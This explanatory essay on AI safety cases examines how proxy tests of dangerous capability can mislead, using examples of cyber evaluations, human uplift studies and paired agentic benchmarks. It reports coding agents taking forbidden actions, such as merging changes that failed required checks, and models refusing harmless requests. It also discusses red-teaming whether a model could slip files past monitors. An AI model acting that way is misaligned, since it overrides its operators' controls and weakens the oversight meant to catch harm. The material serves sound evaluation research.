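A developer can try to repair an inability argument by making sure that any model able to do the proxy task passes it. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of people doing the task. If the model still fails, poor instructions are a less likely explanation.

Suppose this training reduces the share of dangerous models that fail the task from 50 to 20 percent. Some harmless models will learn the task too, so suppose their failure rate drops from 95 to 80 percent. A model that fails then has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 5.5 percent. The training also causes more false alarms, because 180 of the 900 harmless models now pass, up from 45.

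Training can still fail to bring out an ability. Clymer and colleagues note that the examples may be too few or too similar, or that the model may be able to do the task only by a method the examples don't show. Goemans and colleagues add that a government might have better training data than the evaluators. If the dangerous task doesn't require the proxy skill, the model's failure to show that skill after training is no more informative than its failure before.

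Repeated attempts help when failures are due to chance. If every dangerous model passes the proxy in half of its attempts, only 3 percent will fail five independent attempts in a row. A model that fails all five then has about a 0.4 percent chance of being dangerous, even if each harmless model has a 5 percent chance of passing on each attempt. But if half of the dangerous models fail every time, because the proxy requires a skill that the dangerous task does not, more attempts can't bring that chance below 5.5 percent.

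The test conditions can also cause the same failure every time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on how much text a model may process, which stops the model before it finishes. Evaluators who read the records of each run can notice this and raise the limit, while those who see only the scores may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

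### Proxies that are part of the dangerous task

The ordering has better support if the proxy is a step required by every route to the harm. Google DeepMind uses multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry in roughly this way. It describes the type of knowledge they test as necessary, but not sufficient, for helping someone cause harm, and treats low scores as an indirect sign of lower risk.

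The ordering can fail even when the easier task is a necessary step in the harder one. In ConsisEval, models sometimes failed an easier question but solved a harder one that contained its steps. The evaluators may also be wrong that the step is necessary.

A more basic problem is that the model may not be working alone. Suppose a harmful task has two parts. A person succeeds at the first part 90 percent of the time and at the second part 1 percent of the time. The model always fails at the first part but succeeds at the second part 50 percent of the time.

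| | First part | Second part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| **Model alone** | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| **Person and model together** | 90% | 50% | 45% |

An evaluator who used the first part as a proxy would correctly conclude that the model can't do the task, but would miss that the model makes this person 50 times as likely to succeed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this ratio *harmful capability uplift*. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone and both together. Such experiments can take months to plan, run and analyse, and for the most dangerous tasks they also have to use proxies.

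Sometimes a model can do the separate parts of a task but fail to complete the whole task. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), outside testers from Irregular report that Beam succeeded in 43 to 60 percent of attempts on average in several categories of separate cyber tasks, but completed none of the longer scenarios. Reflection concluded that the cyber risk was limited.

The complete scenarios are closer to a real attack than the separate tasks, so failing them is better evidence. But the result also depends on the number of attempts. If a scenario had five independent steps and the model succeeded at each half the time, it would complete about one run in 32 and have a 39 percent chance of failing 30 runs in a row. Irregular also found that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks, and those operators may be able to do the planning that the model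 can't.

### Testing beyond the proxy

An evaluator can also spot-check safe tasks that are harder than the proxy. If the model succeeded at any of them, that would cast doubt on the conclusion about the dangerous task, but finding a rare violation of the ordering may require checking hundreds of tasks, more than many test sets contain.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating the proxy itself. Researchers would describe tasks by several features, measure how similar the tasks are, and show that results on the proxy predict results on similar safe tasks before using the proxy for less similar, dangerous ones. As an example, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than 25 percent of the variation in results on new tasks. This is a modest requirement, because a proxy that explained exactly 25 percent would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 13 percent compared with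 always guessing the average.

An evaluator can test any number of safe tasks without testing the dangerous one. Accurate predictions on the safe tasks make the ordering more plausible, but the dangerous task may differ from them in a way that breaks the ordering.

Developers can allow for some error by leaving a *margin of safety*. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on increasingly difficult versions of a task and measuring the distance between the hardest version it can do and the dangerous task. This margin protects against small mistakes in the ranking and against better tools that raise the model's ability after release, but not against a model that fails the easier versions and can still do the dangerous task.

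The margin can also disappear quickly. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's first set of cyber tests, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Even if those 13 were a random sample of such challenges and the model had one attempt at each, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 21 percent. Under the April 2026 framework, if a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges it still far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too low, but the margin then depends on the company's judgement as well as on the tests.

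### Separating inability from restraint

A model that doesn't do something harmful may be unable to do it or may be holding back. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with paired tests for AI agents that write and run code. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin that requires similar work. For example, a model may be asked to merge a code change that has failed a required check. In the twin, the change has passed. Feng and colleagues ran each version four times and scored a risky task for safety only if the model had completed the harmless twin in all four runs.

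This rule prevents weak models from looking safe. The small model Qwen3.5-4B, running in Claude Code, reliably completed 52 percent of the twins and caused harm in at least one run on 95.5 percent of the matching risky tasks. If Feng and colleagues had counted all the other tasks as safe, its harm rate would have been about 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, also running in Claude Code, completed 92 percent of the twins and caused harm on 20.9 percent of the matching tasks.

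Feng and colleagues exclude a task after a single failure on the twin because they want to be sure that the model can do the work. This rule would exclude about a third of the tasks for a model with a 90 percent success rate. A developer making an inability argument, which claims that the model can't do the work, should instead treat a single success as evidence against the claim.

Paired tests still leave some failures unexplained. Feng and colleagues point out that a model may fail a twin because it lacks the ability or because it refuses a harmless request, and their scoring doesn't distinguish the two. The method also requires a twin that is equally difficult without being dangerous. Such a twin is feasible for merging code, but much harder to create when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with weapons.

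### Stating the ordering as a claim

None of these repairs will be complete, so the developer should state the ordering as a separate claim, with its own evidence and list of possible failures. For Google DeepMind's safety case, the reviewers suggest either testing more widely or adding an argument for why failure on the proxies is evidence about the model's ability in deployment. They also ask developers to say what evidence would overturn the safety case's conclusion, how long the conclusion should hold, and which changes to the model would invalidate it.

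Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and combining them. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure of each of five steps in the inability argument, but only 70 percent sure of the remaining step, that the proxies track the dangerous task. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 54 percent chance of being sound. Being certain of the other five steps would raise this only to 70 percent, so the developer would know to work on the proxies first. If the argument is unsound, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though it may still be.

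Writing the ordering down lets outsiders challenge it directly. When it is left implicit, they see only a list of failed tests and have to work out for themselves why those failures should matter. The written claim can still be false, and a developer can be overconfident about a probability.

### Relying on safeguards as well

The consequences of a violation depend on what else supports the safety case. Two of the reviewers took part in a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It describes an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company's safety case includes Google DeepMind's inability argument but relies mainly on safeguards, such as monitoring the agent's code and making the robots resilient to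 harmful changes.

According to the follow-up, many of the objections would be fatal to an inability argument on its own but matter less here. One of the most serious is that the claims about stealth and awareness depend on the same proxy method, so a flaw in that method could undermine both. The follow-up concludes that a future version should remove the inability argument. The replacement is still only a plan, because nobody has yet gathered evidence that the new safeguards would work.

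Clymer and colleagues expect developers in general to move from arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities (an inability argument) to arguing that it can't get past the safeguards. An AI system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities, and an inability argument would then be false.

That argument needs proxy tasks too, because the red team has to show that a model which fails its tests could not evade the real safeguards. But these proxies can be much closer to the real task, since developers can ask a model to get a harmless file past the actual monitor, whereas they can't let it build a weapon to see whether it succeeds.
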